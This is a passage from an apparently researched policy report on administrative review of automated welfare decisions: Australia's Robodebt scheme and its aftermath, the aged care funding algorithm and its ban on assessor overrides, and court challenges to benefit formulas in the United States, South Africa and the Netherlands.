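A further 114 decisions, about one in five of the 545 cases on the Canberra Times figures, accepted averaging. Some of the people affected may have earned a steady wage, in which case the average would have been close to their actual earnings. But the commission found that the decisions did not consider the relevant provisions and legal principles. So a reviewer could be independent, with full power to substitute a new decision and summon an employer's records, and still accept the department's method because nobody had raised the point of law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman notes that Services Australia is not represented at the first stage of a tribunal appeal. According to Shorten, the commission found that in more than 500 cases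 the government never argued that any law supported what it was doing.

The bigger limit was how few people appealed. Carney calculates that about one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal, though the 545 cases would make it about one in 1,500. None of the averaged debts had a proper legal basis. If each counts as an error, the tribunal caught about 79 per cent of the errors in the debts it reviewed, but only about 0.05 per cent of those across the whole scheme.

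### Why cancelled debts did not add up to a cancelled scheme

When people won at the tribunal, it set aside their debts and substituted decisions in their favour. But each decision settled only one person's debt, and the department went on sending letters to everyone else. The department could have appealed if it disagreed with the tribunal's reasoning, or changed its practice if it agreed. It did neither and, in the commission's words, "felt free to reject the reasoning".

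The first tier of the tribunal heard cases in private and did not publish its reasons, so a person with an identical debt could not read the decisions that would have helped them. If the Department of Social Services had appealed to the second tier, the hearing and the ruling would have become public. Because it never appealed, the commission found, the department "was shielded from the adverse publicity" that the rulings would have attracted.

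Carney regards the failure to appeal as deliberate, and says the commission found the same. There is also evidence of neglect. The commission reported that neither department had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions, identifying statements of legal principle or telling senior officials about significant cases. Averaging cases made up only about 1 per cent of the first-tier social security caseload, so an official who read a hundred decisions at random might have come across one. The tribunal's caseload is large in any year, with 10,682 Services Australia cases finalised in the eleven months to May 2024. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, agencies in general rarely appeal rulings they regard as minor, because complying costs less than contesting a case that depends on its particular facts.

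Neglect may well explain why nobody acted on the first ruling, but it is a poor explanation for what happened in 2018. The Canberra Times reports that Carney, whose appointment to the tribunal had ended in September 2017, published an article on the scheme's illegality in 2018. The article and another tribunal ruling led the Department of Social Services to seek advice from the law firm Clayton Utz. In August 2018 the firm advised in a draft that the legislation did not permit averaging in this way. The department left the advice in draft and did not act on it. Holmes wrote that the advice should have led officials to suspend averaging immediately, or at least to seek further advice from the Solicitor-General at once.

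The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation also failed to stop the scheme. According to the extracts published by Self Employed Australia, the Department of Social Services hid its lawyers' 2014 advice from the investigators, and the commission called the episode the loss of one of the best opportunities to end the scheme. Carney says the commission also found that the Ombudsman's office did not use its strong powers and left its own doubts about legality out of its reports.

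The departments treated even suicides as individual cases. The commission knew of several people with alleged debts who had died by suicide. It found that these deaths may have prompted reviews of the individual files, but did not prompt either department to review the scheme.

### The Federal Court

The important court case was *Amato v Commonwealth*, in which Justice Davies of the Federal Court made orders on 27 November 2019 that the debt was unlawful because no probative evidence supported it. That month the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income. A class action followed, and the government settled it in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. Earlier that year it had decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

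The order was public and every averaged debt had the same legal defect, so the government could not plausibly treat the order as limited to one case, as it had treated hundreds of tribunal rulings. The class action then extended the relief to people who had never complained.

This remedy was also slow. Two years and eight months passed between Carney's first ruling and the *Amato* order. Carney contrasts this with *Green v Daniels*, which took only months. That 1977 High Court case was about refusing unemployment benefit to school leavers over the summer. One reason for the Robodebt delay was that lawyers could not see exactly what they were challenging. Even Peter Hanks, the experienced barrister who ran the two Federal Court challenges, did not know the finer details of the method, because the government had kept them secret.

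### Would an appeal or publication have ended it sooner?

Justice Murphy, the Federal Court judge who approved the class action settlement, said the government could have avoided the hardship if it had heeded the tribunal or appealed to a court that could settle the question. The Commonwealth Ombudsman quoted this passage from his 2021 judgment.

An appeal against the March 2017 ruling would probably have forced the department to defend its method in public. If the department had lost, the tribunal would have published its reasons, and if it had won, the recipient could have gone to the Federal Court. It is hard to see what defence the department could have offered, since government lawyers had doubted the method in 2014 and a court rejected it in 2019. If an appeal had ended averaging by March 2018, it would have prevented about 420,000 of the 794,000 debts, assuming the department raised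 them at an even pace from September 2016 to November 2019. The pace was not even, so this is only a rough estimate.

Publishing rulings without an appeal is a weaker remedy. By March 2018, as Carney acknowledges, every interested Australian knew that the scheme relied on crude automation, and the 2018 article set out the legal objection. The article alarmed officials enough that they sought advice, but senior people failed to act on it. Several hundred published rulings might have been harder to ignore than one article by a critic, and they would have given other recipients and their advisers something to cite. They would not have forced the department to stop.

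A later case gives a partial test. For years, Services Australia's computers had misallocated wages when a pay period overlapped two benefit fortnights, producing at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments. In August 2024 a panel of three tribunal members, led by the tribunal's president, published its ruling on the issue, *FTXB*. In October the Department of Social Services announced that it would review the affected debts using its own interpretation of the law instead of the panel's. The Commonwealth Ombudsman pointed out that the ruling cast doubt on the department's method. Carney is more generous, and credits officials with suspending recovery of the debts reasonably promptly.

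So even a prominent published ruling did not bind the department, but this time the disagreement was public and the courts resolved it. In 2025 a majority of the Full Federal Court disagreed with the panel, and in 2026 the High Court dismissed a benefit recipient's appeal in the same case, *Chaplin*. It held that where an official knows when income was received but cannot establish when the person earned it, the income counts in the fortnight it was received. Parliament had meanwhile passed retrospective legislation and set up a compensation scheme. An agency that declines to follow a tribunal may therefore have a respectable argument, but Robodebt's officials did not submit theirs to a court until a recipient forced them to.

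Publication and a duty to appeal would not help when nobody brings a case, as happened with the Targeted Compliance Framework, Australia's automated system for penalising unemployed people who miss their obligations. In April 2022 Parliament made cancelling payments discretionary, but the software kept cancelling them as if this were still mandatory. Carney notes that the tribunal neither detected the problem nor referred it to anyone. According to a 2025 Ombudsman's report that Carney cites, the employment department took ten months to pause the cancellations after recognising the problem.

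### The recommendations and what became of them

The commission made 57 recommendations, 56 of them numbered. The Australian Government accepted all the numbered ones, at least in principle. It rejected the unnumbered one, which was to repeal the rule that automatically exempts Cabinet documents from freedom of information requests. This is a serious omission because such secrecy had helped hide how Robodebt worked. The government responded as follows to the recommendations most relevant to review.

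| Recommendation | What the commission asked for | What had happened by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 17.1 | A consistent legal framework for automation, with a clear path to review, plain-language explanations, and business rules and algorithms open to independent experts | A public consultation ended in January 2025, and in July 2026 ministers promised a framework |
| 17.2 | A body to monitor and audit automated decisions | Carney found no sign of one with clear enforcement powers |
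| 20.1 and 20.3 | Systems to bring important tribunal rulings to the attention of senior officials | Services Australia analyses incoming rulings for systemic implications and shares information with the Department of Social Services |
| 20.2 | Training for the agency's lawyers on appeals and on paying due regard to tribunal rulings | Services Australia has updated its training on government lawyers' duties |
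| 20.4 | Publication of significant first-tier social security rulings | The 2024 Act requires it |
| 20.5 | Restoration of the Administrative Review Council | The council returned in 2024 |

Progress has been quickest on the tribunal and slowest on automation. The legal framework stalled after the consultation, reportedly because departments disagreed about monitoring and enforcement. The July 2026 promise revived it, but Carney found too little detail to be optimistic. Other measures are narrower. A 2026 disability insurance bill provides for notices to say when a computer program made a decision. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must disclose when programs make, or substantially help to make, decisions that significantly affect people. Carney points out that this rule covers the use of a program but not how it works. In 2026 the Ombudsman also found that care assessments did not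 meet two of the commission's recommendations.

The commission also endorsed the view that human judgment is vital in social services and that, in some cases, a human should make the final decision. Robodebt suggests that human involvement is not enough by itself, because the department's review officers applied the same assumption as the software. A final human decision would have helped only if the official had been free to ask for evidence of fortnightly income and had known that an average could not replace it.

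The 2024 Act requires the tribunal to publish any decision that its president considers to involve a significant conclusion of law or to have significant implications for government policy or administration. By the end of July 2025 the new tribunal had published 55 first-tier and 49 second-tier social security decisions. It had finalised 4,358 social security cases by the end of June, so it was publishing roughly one in 40. That may be the right proportion if most cases depend on their particular facts. But the old second tier heard social security cases in public, and the new one does not. The department can no longer keep a ruling from the public by declining to appeal, but the public now depends on the tribunal to choose the right rulings to publish.

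The Administrative Review Council is an advisory body that monitors the system of tribunals and other forms of review. The tribunal's president must now inform ministers, agencies and the council of systemic problems that its cases reveal, and agencies have three months to report to the council on what they have done. The first such referral, in December 2024, concerned the misallocated wages in *FTXB*. The council decided in March 2025 not to hold an inquiry. It has since finished a statement on how agencies should implement court and tribunal rulings, and Carney expects the statement to help.

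### The agencies' own account

In December 2024 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on how four agencies learn from tribunal outcomes. None had a public, agency-wide statement of how it would do this, and the Ombudsman recommended that each publish one with concrete steps. At Services Australia, one of the four, the Payment Accuracy Branch analyses each incoming decision for wider implications before anyone implements it, and the compliance division has a central process for making sure staff understand the tribunal's directions. No system of this kind existed in 2017. But the agency still did not link the data it collected to any clear objective, and it did not study cases that ended without a ruling. About 81 per cent of appeals about Centrelink decisions settle at the second stage, and the Ombudsman could not establish why.

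Services Australia responded with its *Statement of Commitment learning from merits review*, last updated in February 2026. The agency promises a legal review of every decision that the tribunal changes, to consider the effect on policy and legislation. Its other commitments are general, such as identifying areas for improvement and sharing insights.

The legal review is a real advance, since a lawyer would have seen each of the 400 or so adverse Robodebt rulings. But that would not have guaranteed action. In 2018 officials had a lawyer's opinion that the method was unlawful and left it in draft. The commission recommended that the Department of Social Services finalise any draft legal advice within three months or record its reasons for not doing so. The new commitment also does not cover settlements, errors that no one appeals, or decisions that the tribunal upholds, which in Robodebt included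 114 that had accepted averaging without examining the law.

### Carney's test of the reforms

Carney is a critic of the scheme who took part in its history, and he has an obvious interest in the view that officials should have listened to the tribunal. But his 2026 article is cautious about what tribunals can do. He imagines the government introducing another scheme with all of Robodebt's features except its illegality, and asks whether the reformed system would stop it.

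A lawful scheme that made many factual errors would be a harder test than another Robodebt. A court eventually dealt with Robodebt because averaging broke the law, but it would have far fewer grounds to intervene over factual errors, as in the invented example of the payroll record with the wrong dates. People would have to rely on merits review, which requires them to know that something is wrong, get through internal review, and appeal.

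Carney finds weaknesses at each stage. People might not learn that software was involved, or how it worked. Government departments have complied inconsistently with a policy requiring them to publish statements about their AI use. Internal review remains compulsory. The department has replaced reconsideration by the original decision-maker with an optional explanation from an expert, but people may still think that step is compulsory. If someone reached the tribunal and won, its president could refer the problem onwards, but nothing guarantees that the department would fix it, or fix it within the three months. Carney concludes that the reforms protect individuals well but do too little about large-scale errors.

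Carney may be too pessimistic in relying on the figure of one debt in 2,000 reaching the tribunal. Robodebt's appeal rate reflects tactics, such as refusing to make a formal decision, that he thinks the reforms have largely ended, and a published ruling could encourage more people to appeal. But even a tenfold increase would bring only one debt in 200 to the tribunal. Early appeals could still expose a general fault if someone recognised it as general and had the power to halt the program.

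Carney therefore wants a regulator with enforcement powers to look for harm without waiting for complaints, while the tribunal continues to correct individual decisions. He also argues that outside experts should have unrestricted access to the algorithms used in welfare, even if the government must build its own systems because suppliers refuse to disclose theirs. Consulting recipients during a program's design would help less, in his view, because the government is unlikely to announce a large savings measure in advance. He suggests launching such a measure as a trial, so that its designers can still change it. The finance department would then have to accept that the expected savings might shrink, as they would have in 2015 if anyone had acted on the results of the Robodebt pilots.

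## Australian care assessments: when reviewers may not change the algorithm's result

Robodebt's internal reviewers could cancel an averaged debt but accepted the averaging, whereas Australian aged care assessors cannot change the software's result even when they disagree with it. Support at Home, the federal programme that pays for care in older people's own homes, began on 1 November 2025 alongside a new Aged Care Act. Since then, an algorithm in the Integrated Assessment Tool, the digital form that assessors complete, has determined how much care the government will fund for each applicant.

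### From an interview to a funding level

According to Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, a trained assessor visits or phones the older person and records details of their health, mobility and circumstances. The form also contains 11 clinical tests and questionnaires, on matters such as continence, depression and memory, and the assessor uses those relevant to the person's situation. The algorithm then turns the answers into a funding level. It follows fixed rules, according to the Australian National Audit Office's outline, *Aged Care Single Assessment System*.

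The calculation has three layers, according to officials' talking points from October 2025. The talking points are in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers released under freedom of information law. The first layer covers what the person can and cannot do, and the second covers how well their current help meets those needs. The third covers "compounding factors", which make care more complex for one person than for another with the same abilities and help.

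Suppose an applicant cannot shower or cook alone and has a daughter who helps only at weekends. The first layer accounts for the lost abilities, and the second accounts for the lack of help on weekdays. If the applicant also has several illnesses that complicate each other, the third layer might raise the funding level.

The third layer relies on regression equations, which give each answer a weight and add up the weighted answers. Statisticians estimate the weights from earlier cases. The Act lets the department derive its method from a population study named in the rules, so that it can identify people whose care needs are significantly higher than other people's. An assessor can see that a person is frail, but can't tell from the visit how that person's total compares with the totals in the study.

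The result is a Support at Home level, a place in the separate Commonwealth Home Support Programme, or a finding that the person does not qualify for ongoing home support. Another algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects who receives a funded place first. For residential care, the Act contains the main priority rule. The assessor recommends an urgency rating. A high rating puts the person in category 1, and a medium or low rating normally leads to category 2 or 3. For home support, the priority criteria are in rules made under the Act.

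Software may make several successive decisions about the same applicant. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement on automated administration actions* (2025), which the Act requires, lists decisions on the funding level, the priority category, the allocation of places and the order of allocation.

### Why assessors cannot override the level

Under section 78 of the Act, the System Governor, the official in charge of the system, must set each person's level "in accordance with any criteria, methods or procedures" in the rules. The criteria are in section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025. In its talking points, the department calls that section "prescriptive" and says it does not allow an ongoing level different from the tool's. The System Governor has passed the power to decide to assessment delegates, who formally issue the decision but must issue the level the algorithm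 produces.

Assessors may use the software's override function to recommend residential care or certain short-term help, such as end-of-life care, but not to move someone from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support. The system prompts them for a reason when they override a result. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise any that broke the guidance with the organisations employing the assessors, as part of managing their contracts. These organisations hold five-year contracts worth $1.5 billion in total, so they have a reason to discourage disputed overrides.

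Liao reports that earlier guidance had promised assessors a wider power to override the algorithm, but the department removed it before the tool became mandatory. The department's papers include a plan to announce the updated manual on 31 October 2025, the day before the new Act began. According to one prepared answer, assessors could not override the algorithm for First Nations people, but were to consider using culturally appropriate tests within the form.

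Under these restrictions, assessors control the answers but not the result, so an assessor who thinks the level is too low can only recheck the answers. This helps if an answer is wrong. If all the answers are right, the assessor may be tempted to exaggerate the person's difficulties instead of accepting the level. Exaggeration would also distort the data the department uses to monitor the algorithm.

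### What internal reviewers and the tribunal can change

The Act appears to offer full merits review. Under the 1 November 2025 version (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025), a person has 28 days after notice of a funding level to ask for reconsideration. If the original decision-maker passes the request to another official, that official must be at least as senior and have had no part in the decision. The reviewer can affirm the level, vary it, or set it aside and substitute a new one. The person can then appeal to the Administrative Review Tribunal.

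Under section 564, the reviewer's decision takes effect as if made under the same provision as the original. For a funding level, that provision is section 78, which requires the level to follow the criteria in the rules. The tribunal has only the decision-maker's powers, so it must follow the criteria too. On this reading, a reviewer or tribunal can correct the information used in the calculation, or a result that does not follow the rules, but cannot choose a higher level just because the calculated one will not meet the person's needs.

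Section 83 has broader wording, requiring the System Governor to change a funding level if the assessment was "incorrect or inaccurate" or the decision was incorrect for any other reason. But if the correct level is whatever the criteria produce, a level based on accurate answers is legally correct even when it is clinically unsuitable. An applicant might argue that an assessment is inaccurate if it left out something important, even if every recorded answer is true. This would help only if the form had a place for the missing fact.

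Section 582(4) of the Act also allows an automated decision to be replaced with a new one, but the new decision would presumably still have to follow section 78.

| What went wrong | Can a reviewer or the tribunal put it right? |
|---|---|
| The assessor recorded that the person can shower alone, and they can't | Yes, by correcting the answer and working out the level again |
| The software did not apply the rules properly | Yes, by applying the rules |
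| The answers and calculation are right, but the level is too low for safe care | No |
| The person's health declined after the decision | Usually only through a new assessment |

An applicant may be able to challenge the regression equations. Section 78 binds the decision-maker to what the rules prescribe, but according to a departmental email from October 2025, the rules set out only the first two layers of the calculation and not the equations in the third. An applicant could therefore argue that the equations are the department's own method, more like policy than law, and that a tribunal may examine them and prefer a better method. The department could reply that the Act expressly allows it to derive a method from a study. Even if the applicant won, the tribunal would probably need a statistician to help it apply a different method.

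Reviewers also need information. The Act explicitly requires a new assessment when a reviewer reconsiders a residential care level. For home support, the reviewer must consider the existing assessment report and may ask the person for more information, which gives the person a chance to show that an answer in the assessment was wrong. But the reviewer may never see the person at home, where an assessor would notice a dangerous staircase or an empty fridge.

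If the reviewer does not give notice of a decision within 90 days, the law treats the original decision as affirmed. The person can then go to the tribunal, possibly without anyone in the department having looked at the case again.

### The review figures to June 2026

Liao reports that people made 989 requests for review in about seven months after the tool became mandatory in November 2025, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. That is roughly ten times the 2024–25 monthly rate. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 of the 989 requests.

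| Outcome | Requests | Share of the 606 |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not accounted for | 65 | 11% |

The four reported outcomes cover 541 cases, which leaves 65 without a reported outcome. Reviewers affirmed or changed 224 decisions, and changed 59 per cent of them. If those 65 cases also ended in a ruling, the share changed could be anywhere from 46 per cent, if reviewers affirmed them all, to 68 per cent, if they changed them all.

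The 59 per cent is not the tool's error rate, because people who ask for review have usually noticed something wrong. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If that pace continued, fewer than one in a hundred led to a request for review. Reviewers changed at least 132 decisions, so internal review was not a rubber stamp for every kind of error.

It is less clear what the reviewers corrected. If they kept to the law as the department understood it, they could not correct errors in the formula itself, and most of the changes to home support levels probably came from new or corrected answers. The 92 affirmed decisions would then include any applicants whose answers were accurate but whose level was far too low, along with those whose level was right.

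The withdrawals are also hard to interpret, because some people may have given up while others may have got what they wanted through a correction or a new assessment. The 102 requests without standing may include people who misunderstood the procedure, but the figures don't include reasons. If any of the 383 unfinished requests had passed the 90-day limit, the original decisions would already count in law as affirmed.

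The rise from 170 requests also does not prove that the new system makes more errors, because it coincided with a new programme and heavy publicity. The loss of the override may also have contributed, since applicants who might once have persuaded the assessor to change the result now have to apply for review.

Most evidence that the formula itself can be wrong comes from individual cases. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, says it has more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers benefit from higher funding, and a collection of complaints can't show how common the problem is.

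Motor neurone disease is a clearer example because it can destroy a person's ability to move within months. Liao reports that the tool repeatedly failed to flag people who were deteriorating rapidly as urgent. An assessor could have answered every question correctly on the day of the visit while knowing that the answers would soon be out of date. On 3 June 2026 the government announced a priority assessment pathway for people with the disease.

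### What the Ombudsman found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation of the tool in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the investigation and called human oversight, transparency and review essential to protecting older people. The Ombudsman published the results on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably and was concerned that assessors could not change results they judged clinically inappropriate.

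The Ombudsman also found that public information did not adequately explain how answers lead to results. The department had not met the Robodebt recommendations for open, reviewable automation and a body to audit it. The Ombudsman said that without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box".

A year earlier a departmental official had written in an internal email that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. People who have the regression equations can follow the calculation step by step, but applicants and their advisers did not have them. The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, three weeks before the Ombudsman's report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce a person's result.

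Reproducing a result would show that the software had applied the formula correctly, but not that the formula gives people the care they need. The Ombudsman did not test whether results were clinically right or estimate how many people received a wrong one. Clinicians could test this by assessing a random sample of applicants without seeing the tool's results. Researchers could also follow applicants to see whether those on lower levels had more falls or hospital stays than their clinicians expected.

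The Ombudsman recommended that Parliament let assessment delegates substitute a new decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. Internal reviewers and the tribunal would probably gain the same power.

### The department's reply

The department noted the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. It defended the algorithm by citing 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that informed later changes. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

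The Nationals' press release *Coalition puts the care back into aged care* reports that officials told a Senate hearing that the current algorithm had no live trial before its introduction. The department did try out the questions on thousands of people, but it did so to collect data for building a classification system rather than to test the finished system's results.

The consulting firm Taylor Fry, whose report is among the department's released papers, examined whether 2023 data from 22,002 assessments were good enough to build a classification system. It mainly considered a system that would run "alongside funding assessments rather than determine funding directly" in 2024–25, and thought it prudent to operate such systems for a period without direct effects on funding. Its review did not cover whether the algorithm would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker.

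Taylor Fry also found gaps in the data. Assessors had used each of the two incontinence questionnaires and the depression scale with fewer than 3 per cent of participants (about 660 people). The firm thought this was probably because most participants did not meet the criteria for these tests. Assessors also rarely used the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. The department collected far more data in 2024–25, which may have filled these gaps, but more data do not show whether the revised algorithm gives the right level.

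According to a commentary in Aged Care Insite, a trade publication, each of the tool's 11 clinical tests has an error rate, and these errors compound. They may, but errors in separate tests can also cancel out, so the number of tests alone doesn't tell us how often the final level is wrong. The commentary's stronger criticism is that no studies have established how well the combined assessment predicts the services people receive or what happens to them. The commentary also warns that the algorithm may systematically set funding lower than experts would.

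The department's main argument is that a standard method shares limited funds consistently and fairly. Two people with the same answers get the same level, wherever they live and whoever assesses them. If assessors could override the result, a sympathetic one might give one person more than an equally frail neighbour, and with a fixed budget the extra money would have to come from somebody else.

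This is a serious argument for making overrides difficult, but it does not justify forbidding them. Wrong overrides cost other applicants money, so assessors should need strong evidence to make one, and the department could require a second opinion and audit the results. A total ban is best only if the tool makes no errors worth correcting or if assessors can't tell its errors from its correct results, and the department has not shown either.

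The ban on overrides does not guarantee consistency either, since one assessor may record that a person needs help with dressing and another that the same person manages alone. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the department itself attributes wrong results to assessors' answers. If assessors' judgment varies enough to cause wrong results, the levels the algorithm assigns are less consistent than the department suggests, but if their judgment is reliable, there is less reason to deny them an override.

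### Proposals to restore human judgment

In 2026, opposition senator Anne Ruston introduced a bill to restore the override. It would let qualified assessors change a result when they believed the tool had underestimated someone's needs or priority. It would also require decision notices to explain how the department had used the tool. People assessed since 1 November 2025 would have a right to reassessment if they thought the algorithm's result was wrong.

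The Senate passed the bill on 2 July 2026 with the support of the Coalition, the Greens and independent senator David Pocock, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The Labor government voted against it and later moved to shut down debate. Aged Care Insite reported that the bill had stalled.

The bill's main strength is that it would restore authority to the person who has seen the applicant. But it would allow assessors to correct only underestimates, so people whose levels were too high would keep them and total spending would rise. Without more staff, a large number of reassessments would also lengthen the queue for people who had not yet been assessed. About 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, and the average wait was 53.5 days.

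The government offered a concession as the Senate prepared to vote, but SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026) reported on 2 July that the concession had failed to satisfy critics. Liao describes the resulting escalation pathway for complex cases in which the algorithm's funding level does not seem to match the person's needs. Assessors can change the information entered into the system, but the algorithm still sets the level. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called the change sensible, but wanted independent advocates to take part and asked for clarity on how people could appeal.

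The pathway may still help if it prompts a second, more experienced person to look for something the first assessor missed. It doesn't help someone whose answers were complete and correct the first time, because another person with the same information would get the same result.

The government also expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. Its value will depend on whether the reviewer may change the algorithm's result and on how rare a case must be to qualify. The Ombudsman proposed testing whether a result was clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. If the formula gives too little weight to a common condition, unsuitable results could be common too, and a test of exceptional circumstances might exclude most of the people affected.

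The government has separately commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities, due to report in the first half of 2027. The review could examine the tool's clinical accuracy, which the Ombudsman did not test. If it found a general fault, the government could amend the formula for everyone, which would help people who never complain.

Pressure for a wider override has continued. A Senate inquiry into Support at Home was due to report on 24 November 2026, according to the law firm MinterEllison's *New aged care reforms* (2026). A few days after that date, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) described an interim report in which a Senate committee called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm. The committee found that flawed scoring caused severe delays in care and drove up costs. Correcting the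 scores would not remove all the delays, because they also have other causes, such as the queue for assessments and the limited number of funded places.

### Disability budgets

The same legal issue arises in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for Australians with permanent and significant disability. Parliament has passed the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill 2026, as Disability Insider (2026) reported on 20 August. It changes the rules on who can join the scheme, how participants' plans work and how they can use their funding. Butler, the responsible minister, adds in *Legislation to secure the future of the NDIS passed by the Senate* that it clarifies how decisions about supports work and whom they apply to, and sets out safeguards for participants who need 24-hour care.

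The bill's notices of computer-made decisions could help someone spot a possible error and prepare an appeal, but they would not give the reviewer more power over the budget.

As with care levels, a tribunal's power to choose a different budget depends on whether the law binds the official to the tool's figure. If it does, the tribunal can correct a record that understates how often the person needs help at night, but it can't substitute its own figure.

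Statutory safeguards for particular groups can help even where the algorithm's figure is binding. A tribunal can apply a safeguard for people who need 24-hour care because the agency has to apply it too. This protection is more secure than an official's discretion, which the official might never use. But it covers only situations the drafters foresaw, so it may not protect someone with an unusual combination of needs.

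## Court challenges to automated benefit systems outside Australia

An Australian tribunal that has to apply a care formula can't consider whether the formula is a good one, but a court can strike down an unlawful formula. In some countries, a formula is unlawful if it is arbitrary. Judges in two American states have blocked formulas much like the one used in Australian aged care.

### Care formulas in Idaho and Arkansas

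Idaho's Medicaid programme (public health insurance for people on low incomes) funds support for adults with developmental disabilities. An assessor records what a person can do, and a formula uses that record to set a yearly budget. After the state changed its calculations in 2011, many budgets fell. Several people sued in 2012, and their case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, became a class action on behalf of about 4,000 people.

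Idaho at first refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret, but the lawsuit forced it to do so. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, whose Idaho branch brought the case, the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its historical records as faulty and built the formula from the rest. An early court order protected people from some cuts while the case continued. In 2016 a federal judge held that the formula produced arbitrary budgets and so violated the constitutional right to due process, which limits how the government may take a benefit away. He ordered the state to improve the formula, test it regularly and explain budgets properly, but did not set anyone's budget himself. The parties settled in 2017, and the state agreed to develop a new method.

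In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of home care a Medicaid patient needed. From 2016, an algorithm used about 60 facts about each person to choose a category with a fixed number of hours. The Verge reported in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32. The litigation revealed that the software did not properly account for diabetes and miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong result.

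A state judge temporarily blocked the cuts in February 2017, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in November. In May 2018 the judge ruled that the state had adopted the algorithm without giving the public proper notice. This ground was easy to prove and protected everyone on the programme, but it did not address whether the hours were right. The state could try again with the correct procedure, and in 2019 it introduced a different assessment system.

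### South Africa's automated means test

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults under 60 who could not support themselves. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23. Under rules made in 2022, people could apply only online, and software checked whether they were poor enough to qualify. A think tank and a campaign group, #PayTheGrants, challenged these rules in the High Court of South Africa in July 2023 (*Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, 2025).

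The software made two checks. It searched government databases, including tax, unemployment insurance and student aid records, for signs that the applicant had another source of income. It also checked with the applicant's bank how much money had come into the account that month, and refused the grant if the total was above R624. If the results conflicted, the software used the bank's result.

The bank check counted every deposit as income. Someone with no earnings would fail it after receiving R700 to buy groceries for a neighbour or borrowing R700 from a cousin. The databases were out of date, so people could also fail because they had once been students or claimed unemployment insurance. The applicants cited a 2021 report by university researchers and the Treasury which suggested that the checks wrongly rejected about 35 per cent of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million.

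A refused applicant could appeal, but the rules did not allow new evidence. Someone refused because of a deposit of grocery money could not explain it, and the reviewer saw only the information that had led to the refusal. According to Roberts (2026), the applicants put the databases' error rate at 33 per cent and said that 99 per cent of appeals failed. If a third of the people who appealed had been wrongly refused, the appeals corrected at most about 3 per cent of those errors. These are the challengers' own figures, but a success rate near zero is unsurprising when reviewers can't consider anything new. During the case the government conceded that the appeal process was too narrow.

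Judge Twala ruled in January 2025 that both checks were unconstitutional and invalid. He also held that "income" means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, and that "financial support" means regular payments the person has a legal right to receive. His order changed the rules to let people submit new evidence on appeal and apply at the agency's offices.

The judge did not need the software's code to reach these findings. Refused applicants had explained in sworn statements why they failed the checks, and the government did not contradict them. The government's own reports had described the bank check as a blunt instrument, and both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable.

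The judge went further than most courts would by also finding that the government had used the checks to cut the number of people it paid. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022. *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an article from Wits University, attributes the fall to the new digital process. But the same rules also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350, so some people lost the grant because of the lower limit rather than a software error.

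The judge declared the R370 payment and the R624 limit invalid because inflation had eroded them, but even he left the new figures to the minister, since a court is "not empowered" to make budgets and has no expertise in them. The government asked for about two years to fix the problems, but the judge gave it four months to produce plans for raising the grant and for paying the 10 to 15 per cent of successful applicants who went unpaid each month.

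The government then appealed. An appeal normally suspends a court order in South Africa, so the government has already had nearly the two years it asked for. Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, reported that the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled by 25 November. About 8 million people were still receiving R370. Before the hearing, the Institute for Economic Justice said in *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026) that millions remained excluded.

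The case has also delayed a planned permanent income support policy, because the Treasury wants to see the judgment first. According to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, the government told the appeal judges that the High Court's order could cost up to R139 billion a year. If that estimate is roughly right, it helps explain why the government is fighting the case so hard, and it shows how much more is at stake in a ruling on a method than in one person's appeal.

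### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

A court's ruling on a rule affects everyone subject to that rule, even when the court is wrong. For years, Dutch courts approved harsh demands for the repayment of childcare benefit. The country's highest general administrative court, a division of the Council of State (Raad van State), later apologised for its part. It examined its own rulings in *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* ("Lessons from the childcare benefit cases", 2021).

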